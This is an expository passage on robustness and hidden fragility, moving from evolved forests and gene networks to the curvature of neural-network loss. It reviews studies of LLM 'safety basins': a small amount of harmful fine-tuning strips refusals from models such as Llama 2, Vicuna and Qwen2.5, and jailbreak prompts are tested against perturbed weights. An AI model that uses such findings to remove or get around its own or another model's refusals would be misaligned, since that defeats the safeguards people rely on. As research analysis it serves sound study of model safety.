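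### Rare sparks in evolving forests

Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) replaced the designer of the HOT forest with mutation and selection in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*. They began with 1,000 random forests on 16-by-16 grids. In each generation, every forest left two copies, and on average one site on one of the two copies changed from tree to empty or from empty to tree. Forests with a yield below 0.4 died. If more than 1,000 remained, those with the lowest yields died too.

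Sparks were most common in the top left corner. By the formula Zhou and colleagues used, a spark was about 77,000 times as likely to land there as in the bottom right corner. Only about 1% landed beyond the diagonal between the other two corners.

Selection scored one type of forest, the "tortoises", on average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by probability. It scored the other type, the "hares", on a single spark in each generation, which struck all of them at the same site. Both types evolved compact patches separated by firebreaks, much like a deliberately designed forest. But the hares lost their firebreaks near the bottom right corner, because in any generation when no spark landed there, a hare with a tree in one of those gaps scored slightly higher than one without.

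Zhou and colleagues reserved 50 places for each type and let the two compete for the other 900. The hares held nearly all of these for long periods, until a spark landed near the bottom right corner, pushed their yields below 0.4 and cut their numbers to 50. The tortoises survived and spread until the hares outcompeted them again. Without reserved places, one type took over within about 10 generations, mostly by luck. The tortoises lasted indefinitely if they won, but the hares eventually died out even after winning.

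Both types faced the same spark probabilities and mutated in the same way, so the hares' extra fragility must come from how they were scored for selection. The hazard distribution never changed. The hares died from a hazard that had always been present but was too rare to matter in short-term competition. In the designed forest, by contrast, the designer counts rare sparks at their true probability and accepts the risk.

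The mutation rate matters here too, but in a different way than it did for the digital organisms. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the tortoises with forests that were scored like hares but mutated slowly, they saw similar cycles. A slowly mutating forest can keep a firebreak through many generations when the firebreak brings no benefit. Frequent mutation helps forests adapt faster to common sparks, but it also makes them lose protection against rare ones faster.

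Letting forests migrate between habitats comes closer to testing what happens when hazards change. *Evolutionary dynamics and highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2005) compares a habitat where sparks are equally likely everywhere with one where they are concentrated in some places. Generalists evolve in the first habitat and specialists in the second. When forests can migrate, a rare spark eventually wipes out the specialists in the second habitat. Generalists then move in, adapt, and become vulnerable too.

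The earlier paper adds that generalists use a roughly even grid of firebreaks. In the skewed habitat they are safe but do less well than specialists, as with equal protection in the five-region example. Generalists therefore lose some yield when the hazards change, while specialists die from a rare event in their own habitat. Neither account quantifies these losses or describes how specialists would fare in the even habitat.

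Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies to mass extinctions. Large meteor impacts may be so destructive to life on the surface because they are rare enough for vulnerable specialists to evolve between them, while microbes deep underground are hardly affected. This is speculation, and the model gives it little support because all its sparks are equally strong, so it cannot compare the effect of rarity with the effect of severity.

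Adaptation within one lifetime may have a similar drawback. Stromberg and Carlson modelled an immune system that adapts to the infections it meets. They attribute the immune system's decline with age to the adaptation itself rather than to the deterioration of particular cells.

A firebreak along a diagonal of the grid takes up 16 of the 256 sites, so a random mutation breaches it one time in 16, while an attacker who chooses the mutation can breach it every time. The evolved forests still relied on such barriers after many generations of random mutation. But Zhou and colleagues tracked deaths from sparks and did not measure how much harm the worst mutations would do.

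### Selecting gene networks for tolerance of noise

Organisms must also withstand noise, the random fluctuations in their own chemistry. Evolving to do so could make them more robust to mutation as a side effect. Draghi and Whitlock (2015) note that noise may cause parallel changes in robustness to mutation. In the simulations of *Chaotic Gene Regulatory Networks Can Be Robust Against Mutations and Noise* (2007), the two kinds of robustness were correlated, at least over short sequences of gene activity.

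In *Emergence of robustness against noise*, Peixoto (2011) studied how such selection changes the structure of a gene network. In his model, each gene is on or off, and at every step it takes the majority value of its inputs from other genes. Noise flips each input with probability P. In the correct state all genes are off, so a gene that is on counts as an error. Fitness falls as the long-run share of errors rises. Because connections use an organism's energy or time, the model keeps the average number of inputs per gene fixed.

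More inputs make a gene more reliable. With P = 0.15, a gene with five inputs is wrong about 2.7% of the time even when all the genes that regulate it are right. With 15 inputs, it is wrong about 0.06% of the time. The total number of inputs is too limited for every gene to have 15, but a few genes can, and these can regulate the rest. Peixoto found that when selection is weak, the network stays random. Above a critical strength of selection, a small, densely connected core appears and does most of the regulation. As selection becomes stronger, the core becomes smaller, denser and more isolated from the other genes.

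Yeast partly fits this picture. Of the 6,402 genes in Peixoto's data, only 182 regulate others, and these have about 10 inputs each, compared with an average of 7.5. But in the bacterium *E. coli*, the regulators have fewer inputs than average. Peixoto suggests that the data may be incomplete, and acknowledges that a core could also arise because a protein cannot easily combine regulation with other functions.

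In *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity*, Ghosh Roy, He and colleagues (2021) compared the cores of six species' gene networks with those of 1,000 rewired versions of each network, in which every gene kept its number of links. The real core was smaller in *E. coli* and yeast, but larger in a plant, the fruit fly, the mouse and humans. If strong selection against noise shrinks the core, as it does in Peixoto's model, something else must have enlarged it in those four species.

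### What happens if the core is damaged?

Ghosh Roy and colleagues cite Peixoto's model while discussing how a core makes a network robust to perturbations spread across it and fragile to perturbations of the core. But Peixoto varied only the level of noise, which affects inputs at random throughout the network, and did not damage the core. The claim about fragility goes back to Csete and Doyle's account of bow ties. Ghosh Roy and colleagues hypothesize that a larger core makes this fragility worse, which they leave for future experiments to test.

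Peixoto found some specialization to the level of noise. Networks that evolved under stronger selection usually tolerated a higher maximum level of noise, but some tolerated less than networks that evolved under weaker selection at the same noise level.

His equations can also be used to calculate the effect of damage to the core. For example, a very large network might have an average of five inputs per gene, with noise flipping 15% of the inputs at each step. One version is wired randomly. In the other, 1% of the genes form a core with 15 inputs each, and every input in the network comes from this core. Then 1% of all genes become permanently stuck in the wrong state.

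| Network | Errors without damage | Errors with a random 1% of genes stuck | Errors with the best-connected 1% stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wiring | 4.4% | 6.3% | about 8% |
| Small core | 2.8% | 4.2% | 97% |

The network with a core does better than the random one in the first two columns and fails almost completely in the third. Losing the whole core is an extreme case, but in the equations a much smaller loss is enough. With a tenth of the core stuck, errors in the rest of the network rise only to about 8%. With about a fifth stuck, which is one gene in 500 across the whole network, the wrong inputs spread through the core until nearly all of it is wrong, and the other genes follow.

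In this model, selection for tolerance of random noise creates a severe weakness to targeted damage, which a random network with the same number of connections lacks. But the weakness depends on the limit on connections. If every gene could have 15 inputs, errors would be rare without any core. Real networks may also behave differently, because genes do not simply follow a majority. Peixoto notes that experimenters can individually repress most of yeast's regulators without killing it. This agrees with the calculation, in which the rest of the core overrides a single faulty member, but it doesn't show what happens when many fail together.

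### Flaws that robustness hides

Robustness may also allow flaws to build up unnoticed. Whitacre explains that mutations can accumulate when they leave an organism's traits unchanged. In simulations he reviews, gene networks with the same output could differ almost as much as randomly chosen networks.

The best-known example involves Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins keep their proper shape. In 1998, Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that when they reduced Hsp90 activity in fruit flies, some developed deformed wings, eyes or legs. Different strains tended to have different deformities, which suggested that the flies already carried the responsible genetic variants and that Hsp90 had been masking their effects. They made the deformities common by breeding from affected flies, and after several generations the deformities persisted even in flies with normal Hsp90.

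A single change could therefore expose the effects of many older ones. One could infer that selection built this masking, perhaps as protection against mutation. *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks* (Proulx and Phillips, 2005) describes a common form of this inference, in which the surprising robustness of gene networks suggests that this robustness evolved.

In 2003, Aviv Bergman and Mark Siegal simulated complex gene networks and disabled genes one at a time. Disabling most genes, and perhaps all of them, revealed hidden variation, and measurements of gene activity in yeast with single genes deleted suggested the same. The simulation selected for networks that settled into a stable pattern of activity, but not for masking itself. If the loss of almost any gene reveals hidden variation, the masking by Hsp90 is weak evidence that selection favoured the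 protein because it masks variation.

Once a protective mechanism exists, whatever its origin, selection could nevertheless make the hidden weakness worse. Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, argues that protection reduces the harm from flaws in the protected trait, so selection will often favour a version that takes fewer resources to make but performs less well. Suppose such a version of some protein raises an organism's fitness by 1% through the resources it saves, but causes errors that lower fitness by 5%. Selection will remove it. If a protective mechanism reduces the loss from errors to 0.5%, selection will favour that version instead. The organism is then slightly fitter than before, but if the mechanism fails, it loses the full 5%.

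Frank's argument explains how robustness to random flaws could make a system depend on one component, which then becomes a target. The experiments with Hsp90 show that such a component can exist, but not that the flies came to depend on it in this way. Showing that would require comparing how well populations that evolved with and without the protection function in its absence.

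## How much worse is a chosen weight change than a random one?

Neural networks allow a cleaner test than cells or evolving populations. Anyone with a copy of the weights can compare the damage from a random change with the damage from a change of the same length in a chosen direction. For small changes, the difference in damage depends on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.

### The average direction and the steepest one

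Let a be a change of length ε to a list of k weights, w. If the change is small,

L(w + a) − L(w) ≈ g·a + ½ a<sup>T</sup>Ha,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. As in the sloppy models of cells, the second term separates into ½ Σ λ<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>², with a curvature λ<sub>i</sub> and a distance a<sub>i</sub> for each of k independent directions.

If the direction of a is random, the squares a<sub>i</sub>² still add up to ε², and since chance favours no direction, each averages ε²/k. The gradient term averages zero, because a and −a are equally likely. The loss therefore rises on average by

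ε² × trace/(2k),

where the trace is the sum of all k curvatures. A change of the same length along the steepest direction raises the loss by

ε² × λ<sub>max</sub>/2,

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest curvature. The gradient can add up to ε times its own length. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, call the average increase average-direction sharpness and the largest possible increase worst-direction sharpness.

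Suppose a network has a million weights, a gradient of zero, and a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in the rest, so the trace is 1,000. A random change of length 1 raises the loss by 1,000/2,000,000 on average, or 0.0005. A change of length 1 along one of the steep directions raises it by 50, 100,000 times as much. But the damage grows with the square of the length, so a random change needs to be only about 316 times as long to do the same harm on average.

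Tests with random noise can easily miss this weakness. A second network with a curvature of 1 in 1,000 directions has the same trace, so random changes harm it just as much on average, but its worst change of length 1 raises the loss by only 0.5. In a third network with a curvature of 0.001 in all million directions, a chosen change would be no worse than a random one. At a minimum of the loss, having many weights creates a gap between chosen and random changes only if the curvature is uneven. Very uneven curvature is common, though, as the sloppy models showed.

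Away from a minimum, the gradient also makes a chosen weight change worse than a random one of the same size. A random change to k weights typically has only about 1/√k of its length along the gradient, which is a thousandth for a million weights. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives the full distribution of this fraction. By its formula, the chance that a random change to a million weights has even 1% of its length along the gradient is less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>, so nobody could find the worst direction by trying random ones.

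### Equal steps with different signs

Sun and colleagues also measured the gap in trained networks. In their main comparison, both changes moved every weight by the same amount and differed only in which weights went up and which went down. These directions were random for the random change and followed the sign of the gradient for the chosen one. If a million weights each affect the loss equally, their small effects all add up under the chosen change, but nearly all of them cancel under the random one, leaving the equivalent of about a thousand.

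One of the networks, ResNet-34, sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with 72.5% accuracy. Moving each weight by 0.001 in a random direction made no real difference. When the gradient determined the direction of each move, accuracy fell to 22.2%. With steps of 0.01, accuracy was 30.3% after the random change and 0.1% after the chosen one, which is no better than guessing.

| Task and score | Unchanged | Random, 0.001 | Chosen, 0.001 | Random, 0.01 | Chosen, 0.01 |
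|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, accuracy | 72.5 | same | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy | 94.3 | same | 36.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| Sentence parsing, accuracy | 87.3 | same | 80.6 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 35.33 | same | 33.62 | 34.82 | 0.17 |

("Same" means within 0.1 of the unchanged score. BLEU compares a translation with one by a human.)

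In all four rows, a random change had to be at least roughly ten times as large as a chosen one to do the same damage. The fifth task, predicting the next word of a text, fits this pattern. These ratios may understate the gap, because the gradient at the original weights gives the worst direction only for very small steps. A search that recalculated the gradient along the way could find a more damaging change.

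The gap was wider when only a few weights changed. On ImageNet, changing 100 randomly picked weights by 1 each had no effect, but changing 100 chosen weights by the same amount reduced accuracy to 0.1%. A memory bit error is even more concentrated, since it alters a single stored number. Normalization layers, which rescale signals between other layers, were the most sensitive parts of both ResNet-34 and the translation network. Sun and colleagues suggest that a slight error there can disrupt everything downstream. In that respect, these layers are a little like the hubs of a scale-free network.

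A more recent study, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), points mostly to large weights instead. It divides the neurons of an image classifier into ten groups by the size of their weights. On CIFAR-10, disturbing the group with the largest weights sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing the others hardly mattered. On a harder set of images, the group with the smallest weights was also vulnerable to one type of disturbance, so the size of a weight is an unreliable guide to where a network is fragile.

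### Safety basins

The networks that Sun and colleagues tested are tiny compared with today's language models. For chat models, researchers have mostly tested whether weight changes stop the models from refusing harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They moved each model's weights step by step in a random direction, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At every step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for typical refusal phrases.

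All four models kept refusing at nearly their original rate as the random change grew, until refusals suddenly collapsed. Peng and colleagues call the region before the collapse a safety basin, and found a wider one in a larger model. They scored each model by its average safety over random changes of up to half the size of its weights, where 100 would mean that every changed model refused everything. The basin also depends on the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Removing the standard instructions from an older version of Mistral cut its score from 74 to 21.

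Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples moved both models out of their basins. On a longer list of 520 requests, Llama 2 failed to refuse 0.2% before this fine-tuning and 85.2% after it. Vicuna failed to refuse 2.5% before and 89.2% after. When Peng and colleagues mixed in an equal number of safe examples, both models stayed within their basins and kept refusing.

They propose their score as a way to predict such damage before anyone fine-tunes the model. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73 (or 77 in another table), and Llama 2 held up slightly better. But the experiment compares only two models, and both lost nearly all their refusals. With the largest set of harmful examples, the results were closer, at 95.4% for Llama 2 and 96.7% for Vicuna. Vicuna was also slightly less safe before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that tolerance of random changes predicts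 tolerance of harmful fine-tuning.

Random changes to the weights can even make a model more resistant to attacks on its inputs. Peng and colleagues tested prompts designed to get past the refusals of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and many stopped working after small random changes to the weights. They had only six such prompts for Llama 2, four of which worked on the original model. An attacker could also design prompts to work on several randomly changed copies at once.

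### Cliffs at the same distance

A year later, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) directly compared random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They tested chat models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusals, and found basins for all of these. When they added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, its scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed exactly the same up to a standard deviation of 0.0015. Its programming score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a standard deviation of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

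Basins also appeared in three models that handle images as well as text. They were widest for basic reading of text in images and narrower for reasoning and refusals.

Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had almost no basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The number of weights alone does not explain this. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of k weights has a length of σ√k. Putting this length into the formula for the average rise gives σ² × trace/2, so k cancels out. Adding a billion weights that do nothing would leave the model's tolerance of noise per weight unchanged. If the formula is a fair guide here, larger models must also respond less to the same noise in each weight.

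Chen and colleagues used repeated gradient steps to search for the most harmful weight change of the same length as the random noise. Every ability they tested had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. This shows that the worst direction is far more damaging than a typical one, but we can't tell by how much, since the collapse may have begun at a much shorter distance.

Fine-tuning lies between these extremes. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. For each, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, rescaled it to the length of the noise, and moved the original weights along it.

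- Along the direction of an official update, which used data similar to the original training data, refusals had a basin much like the one under random noise.
- After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions that differed more from the original data, the basins were narrower and their edges sharper.
- After a short run on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly, while mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed intact.

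The third result matters because harmful fine-tuning was far more selective than the worst direction, which destroyed every ability at once. Someone who tested only the model's skills would not have noticed the damage from fine-tuning. Data that are less obviously harmful can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues compared two gradient directions, one from code with hidden security flaws and one from secure answers to the same requests. Moving the weights in either direction preserved general knowledge over a wide range, but refusals had a much narrower basin in the insecure direction.

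These curves show the effect of moving different distances in each direction, but not how far real fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues put the basin's radius for Qwen2.5-7B at about 251. They measured a movement of 152 for the official update, 0.25 or 3.14 for ordinary instruction tuning, depending on the learning rate, and only 0.071 for one run on harmful examples. They count all these runs as within the basin, but the radius of 251 comes from random changes and is a poor guide to how far a model can safely move in a chosen direction. If a run that moves the weights by only 0.071 can remove refusals, as their curves suggest but do not establish, the radius in that direction is thousands of times smaller.

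The width of the basin is uncertain even for random changes. In one table, refusals remain perfect only up to noise of 0.001 per weight. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave refusals unchanged at a scale of 0.01. These figures are hard to reconcile, though both support the claim that most random directions are harmless over some distance. The sampling also leaves up to 10% of directions unaccounted for, and even if 99.9999% of directions were harmless, that would not show how much damage the worst one does.

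### Flat floors and smooth slopes

A basin depends partly on how the network is scored. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to refusing and always picks the more likely answer. Noise can lower that probability to 60% without changing the answer, but a further drop from 51% to 49% makes the model comply. A pass/fail score therefore stays flat and then drops suddenly, even if the probability declines steadily.

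When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, the probability it gave to correct answers, the flat floor and the sharp edge disappeared. They think this explains why their results differ from those of Peng and colleagues, who found basins for safety but not for ability, which peaked at the original weights and fell away gradually. Peng and colleagues had used likelihood to test ability, so the two studies may have measured the same landscape but scored ability differently.

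Chen and colleagues deny that thresholds are the full explanation. They gave one harmful request to Qwen2.5-7B and nine randomly changed copies, each set to always choose the most likely next word. The wording of the answers varied a good deal, but every copy refused. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the noise was too weak to change any word. But there could still be a threshold between refusing and complying, with many different refusals on the same side of it. Their observation that easier tests have wider basins also fits a threshold, because a model that has mastered a task can lose more confidence before it fails.

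The gap between random and chosen changes also appears when the score is smooth rather than pass/fail. Sun and colleagues scored a next-word predictor by log perplexity, where lower is better. Random changes of 0.1 per weight raised it from 4.25 to 4.43, while chosen changes of the same size raised it to 13.25.

In a small language model with 127 million weights, the formula for the average accurately predicted the increase in loss when the noise was small, but its prediction was far too low when the noise was larger. Chen and colleagues trained this ordinary model for comparison with models trained to tolerate noise. Its loss was 3.05 without noise, 3.07 with noise of 0.005 per weight, and 3.13 with noise of 0.01. Doubling the noise made the increase four times as large, as the formula predicts. At 0.03, the formula gives an increase of 0.72, but the actual increase was 3.03, much more than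 the loss's curvature near the original weights would suggest.

The two smaller increases give an estimated trace of about 1,600, or an average curvature of roughly 0.00001 per direction. If no curvature is negative, the largest could be anywhere between that average and 1,600. The range may be wider in practice, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that language models probably have some negative curvatures, which means that training has not reached a true minimum. Negative curvatures lower the trace without reducing the largest curvature, so a model can tolerate noise well partly because rises and falls in the loss cancel out.

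Fine-tuning the same small model did far more damage than random noise for a weight change of the same length. Fine-tuning on web pages, mathematics or code moved the weights by an average of about 0.00005 each and raised the model's loss on the original kind of text by between 0.34 and 0.54. Judging by the units in Chen and colleagues' results, random noise had to be at least 300 times as long to raise the loss as much. For changes of equal length, these figures contradict their argument that benign fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise, because it aims to improve the model. Fine-tuning does more harm because it improves the fit to the new data without protecting old abilities that the new data don't require.

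### Is training to blame?

Highly optimized tolerance would explain the cliffs as a downside of optimization, like the designed forest's sensitivity to flaws in its firebreaks. To test this, researchers would need to train two similar networks, only one of them to tolerate noise in its weights, and search for the worst direction in each. Chen and colleagues trained small models both ways, but compared them under random noise and fine-tuning, not in the worst direction. The ordinary model is also an imperfect control, because ordinary training takes many noisy steps even though it doesn't deliberately add random noise to the weights. Chen and colleagues think those noisy steps may steer the model towards flatter regions.

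At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In almost any smooth function of billions of variables, some direction is far steeper than a typical one. Even a linear function of k variables changes √k times as fast along its gradient as in a typical random direction. For 7 billion weights, √k is about 84,000. An untrained network with random weights also has a gradient, so it would show a large gap too. Chen and colleagues explain their cliffs in a similar way, drawing on research into adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network.

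This argument explains why a chosen change does more damage than a random one, but not why it does so much. If the gradient and all the curvatures were a million times smaller, the ratio between the worst and the average damage would be the same, but neither change would do much damage. Training could therefore still be the reason the worst direction is so steep.

To find out, a researcher could save one network's weights at the start of training, at several points along the way and at the end. For each copy, the researcher would measure the average rise in loss under random noise, then search for the worst change of the same length, using the same search effort each time. The researcher should report the two measurements separately, because their ratio can be misleading. If training reduced the average rise from 0.1 to 0.001 and left the worst rise at 10, the ratio would grow from 100 to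 10,000 even though the worst change was no more harmful than before. The results would support HOT only if the worst rise increased as the average fell. The support would be stronger if training specifically for noise tolerance increased the worst rise more than ordinary training did.

Loss is a better measure for this comparison than pass/fail scores, because an untrained network has no abilities to lose, but its loss can rise even when it is only guessing. The same network can also have many different sets of weights. In a common design, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged but makes the loss 100 times as curved in some directions. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that used this kind of rescaling to make good networks arbitrarily sharp. Peng and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each change to the size of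 a layer's weights, and a fair comparison over training would need something similar.

Measuring curvature is now practical even for very large models. The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, but its trace and largest curvature can be estimated without writing it out. One can shift the weights slightly forwards and then backwards along a direction, compute the gradient at both points, and divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. Repeating this for suitable directions gives the estimates. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, did this for open language models with up to 100 billion weights. They also warn that a popular shortcut, which ignores how different blocks of weights interact, can give badly wrong curvatures.

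Some existing results cover only the random half of this comparison. In a small language model that Chen and colleagues followed through training, the basin gradually widened. Since the number of weights stayed the same, training must have made the model more tolerant of random changes. They did not track the worst direction. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple (2025)* reports a similar effect for random noise in the inputs, instead of the weights, of networks that communicate in pulses. Trained networks that reached high accuracy were less sensitive to this noise than untrained ones.

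*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse (2026)* argues that safety training makes a model's safety fragile by storing its effects in a few sharply curved directions. Benign fine-tuning may start out avoiding these directions, but its path bends towards them. Under three conditions on the geometry, the paper derives a scaling law in which damage grows as the fourth power of training time, because drift into the sensitive directions grows as the square of time and damage grows as the square of the drift. Doubling the length of fine-tuning could therefore multiply the damage by 16.

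*When Safety Routing Breaks (2026)* compares models before and after safety training, which is the nearest thing to a control. It uses the Fisher information, a relative of the Hessian that measures how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. This curvature was confined to fewer directions for safety than for general usefulness, as the other paper would predict, but safety training made it much smaller overall. Benign fine-tuning then increased it again in some of the last layers, and refusals fell much more than accuracy on a science test, which dropped by only about 10%. If safety training had built the fragility in, one would expect that training to have increased the curvature, but here the increase came from later fine-tuning.

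The steep directions may not be specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) filtered later fine-tuning updates through the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most. As controls, they filtered the same updates through random directions that kept an equal share of the update's squared length. Useful and harmful updates both had more effect when filtered through the top directions than through random ones. Useful updates improved mathematics more, and harmful updates increased harmfulness more. Removing the top directions from a mixed update did not selectively remove the harm. It reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

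Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive in these directions, so any update along them tends to change its behaviour a lot. This fits the simpler explanation better than the idea that safety training creates a special weakness. But all their comparisons start from models that had already been extensively trained, so they cannot show whether that training made the sensitive directions steeper or found directions that were steep from the start.

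## Does training with weight noise hide fragility or reduce it?

A model trained to tolerate random noise in its weights might also withstand deliberately chosen changes better, or it might only look safer in tests that use noise. The answer depends partly on what noise training optimizes. In Chen and colleagues' version, a program adds fresh Gaussian noise to every weight for each training example, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Over many examples, this lowers the average loss across models with weights near the original ones.

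If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each weight, and σ is small, that average is approximately

L(w) + (σ²/2) × trace.

Noise training therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the trace, the sum of all the curvatures. The penalty is the same however the curvature is divided among the directions, so a network with a low penalty can still be fragile to weight changes along a few of them.

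### A better average with a worse worst case

The network in the earlier example had a curvature of 100 in ten directions, for a trace of 1,000. Suppose a second network has the same loss but only one curved direction, with a curvature of 500. With σ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.05 for the first network and 0.025 for the second, so noise training favors the second. The second network would also appear twice as robust in a test with small random changes. But a step of length 1 in the worst direction raises its loss by 250, compared with only 50 for the first network.

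At a minimum of the loss, no curvature is negative, so the largest curvature cannot exceed the trace. With a trace of 500, for example, no direction can have a curvature above 500. If noise training pushed the trace below 100, every direction would be less steep than the ten steep directions of the first network. Mild noise training could therefore make the worst case worse, but strong enough noise training must eventually improve it. How strong the noise can be depends on how much increase in ordinary loss the trainer will accept.

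The limit fails when some curvatures are negative, as some probably are in language models. Suppose a network has a curvature of 500 in one direction and −1 in each of 500 others. The trace is zero, so small noise does not raise its loss on average, but the worst step of length 1 still raises the loss by 250.

Evolution strategies optimize a similar average without using gradients. They make many randomly changed copies of a network, score each copy, and move the weights towards the copies that scored well. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues reported that networks trained this way to control a simulated walking humanoid tolerated random weight changes better than networks trained with gradient-based reinforcement learning. This resembles the survival of the flattest in digital organisms. In both cases, tolerance of random changes does not show how the system responds to a deliberately chosen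 one.

### A guarantee with a very short reach

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers every change to the weights, including the worst one. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Let p be the model's average score when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is present in its weights. If someone then moves the weights by a distance r in any direction, the average score under the same noise is still at least

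Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse.

The guarantee works because noise turns one model into a cloud of possible models, and moving the weights moves the centre of that cloud. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so any kind of model that was rare in the old cloud must still be fairly rare in the new one. The formula gives the score for the worst case, in which all the failing models lie together on the side towards which the cloud moves.

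For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues estimate an average safety score of at least 0.9 under weight noise with σ = 0.003. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28, that average is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only for weight changes shorter than 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250, some 65,000 times that limit. It is so much longer because it is spread over about 7 billion directions, while a chosen change goes entirely in one.

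More precise measurements would not extend the guarantee by much. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 random samples. Even if the model had passed on all of them, they could have concluded with 99% confidence only that p was above about 0.99995, which would have raised the guaranteed distance to about 0.012.

Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further than the guarantee covers. Even the short run on harmful examples moved them 0.071, 18 times the guaranteed distance, and the original chat model is about 26 from its base model. To extend the guarantee to even the short run with the same average score, the model would have to tolerate noise of about 0.055 per weight, but its programming score had already fallen to zero at 0.006.

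Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning runs move the weights a distance of 0.01, outside the guaranteed region. At that distance, with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, their formula guarantees a score of only about 0.02. They correctly point out that fine-tuning does not usually follow the worst direction, so a model can often move much further without harm. But whether a move is safe then depends on its direction, and the guarantee was supposed to hold in every direction.

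The guarantee also covers only a model that runs with noise added after the move. It does not limit the damage when the same weights run without noise, and an attacker who has a copy of the weights can leave the noise out.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to prompts, because replacing one word with another affects a model's first layer much like a small change to that layer's weights. They present this as a heuristic, and it covers only a small fraction of replacements, such as swapping a word for the same word with a space in front of it.

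### One small model, trained several ways

Noise training could help more in practice than the theory guarantees. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained several versions of their 127-million-weight model, which uses the GPT-2 design, on web text, including one with ordinary training and one with noise training at σ = 0.01.

A third version used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a form of worst-case training. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill along the gradient, which approximates the most harmful change of that length. It then computes the gradient at the new point and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Because SAM computes two gradients per step, it requires about twice as much computation as the other methods. A fourth version used continuous dropout, which multiplies the signals inside the network by random factors during training.

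Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on new data with an ordinary optimizer and tracked its loss on the original kind of text as the weights moved away from their starting point. A lower loss means less forgetting. In the table below, "short" means an average movement of 0.00005 per weight and "long" means 0.00035.

| Training | Before fine-tuning | Web pages, short | Web pages, long | Mathematics, short | Mathematics, long | Code, short | Code, long |
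|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 3.51 | 8.53 | 3.39 | 7.64 | 3.59 | 8.07 |
| SAM (ρ = 1) | 3.08 | 3.10 | 8.26 | 3.10 | 5.88 | 3.11 | 5.55 |
| Strong dropout | 3.23 | 3.40 | 7.60 | 3.34 | 7.47 | 3.35 | 7.87 |
| Noise | 3.11 | 3.15 | 6.69 | 3.17 | 4.57 | 3.17 | 5.18 |

The noise-trained model started slightly behind the ordinary one but forgot much less on all three kinds of data. It also beat SAM when fine-tuning moved the weights a long distance. SAM was a little better over short distances, so the choice between them depends on how far the weights will move, as well as on the settings. With ρ = 0.1 instead of 1, SAM finished slightly worse than ordinary training at the long distance. Chen and colleagues tried two strengths of SAM but report only one level of noise, so either method might do better with other settings.

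Noise training did not seem to keep the model from learning new material. In a longer run, the noise-trained model and the ordinary one learned a set of instructions at nearly the same rate. Loss on the original text rose from 2.97 to 3.37 in the noise-trained model and from 2.94 to 3.49 in the ordinary one. Scores on other tests before fine-tuning were mixed. For example, the noise-trained model was better at judging the sentiment of film reviews but worse at choosing plausible endings for short passages.

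These results allow a rough check on whether noise training produced the hidden weakness of the two-network example. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the earlier formula for small weight changes to fine-tuning, without its gradient term:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature along the move,

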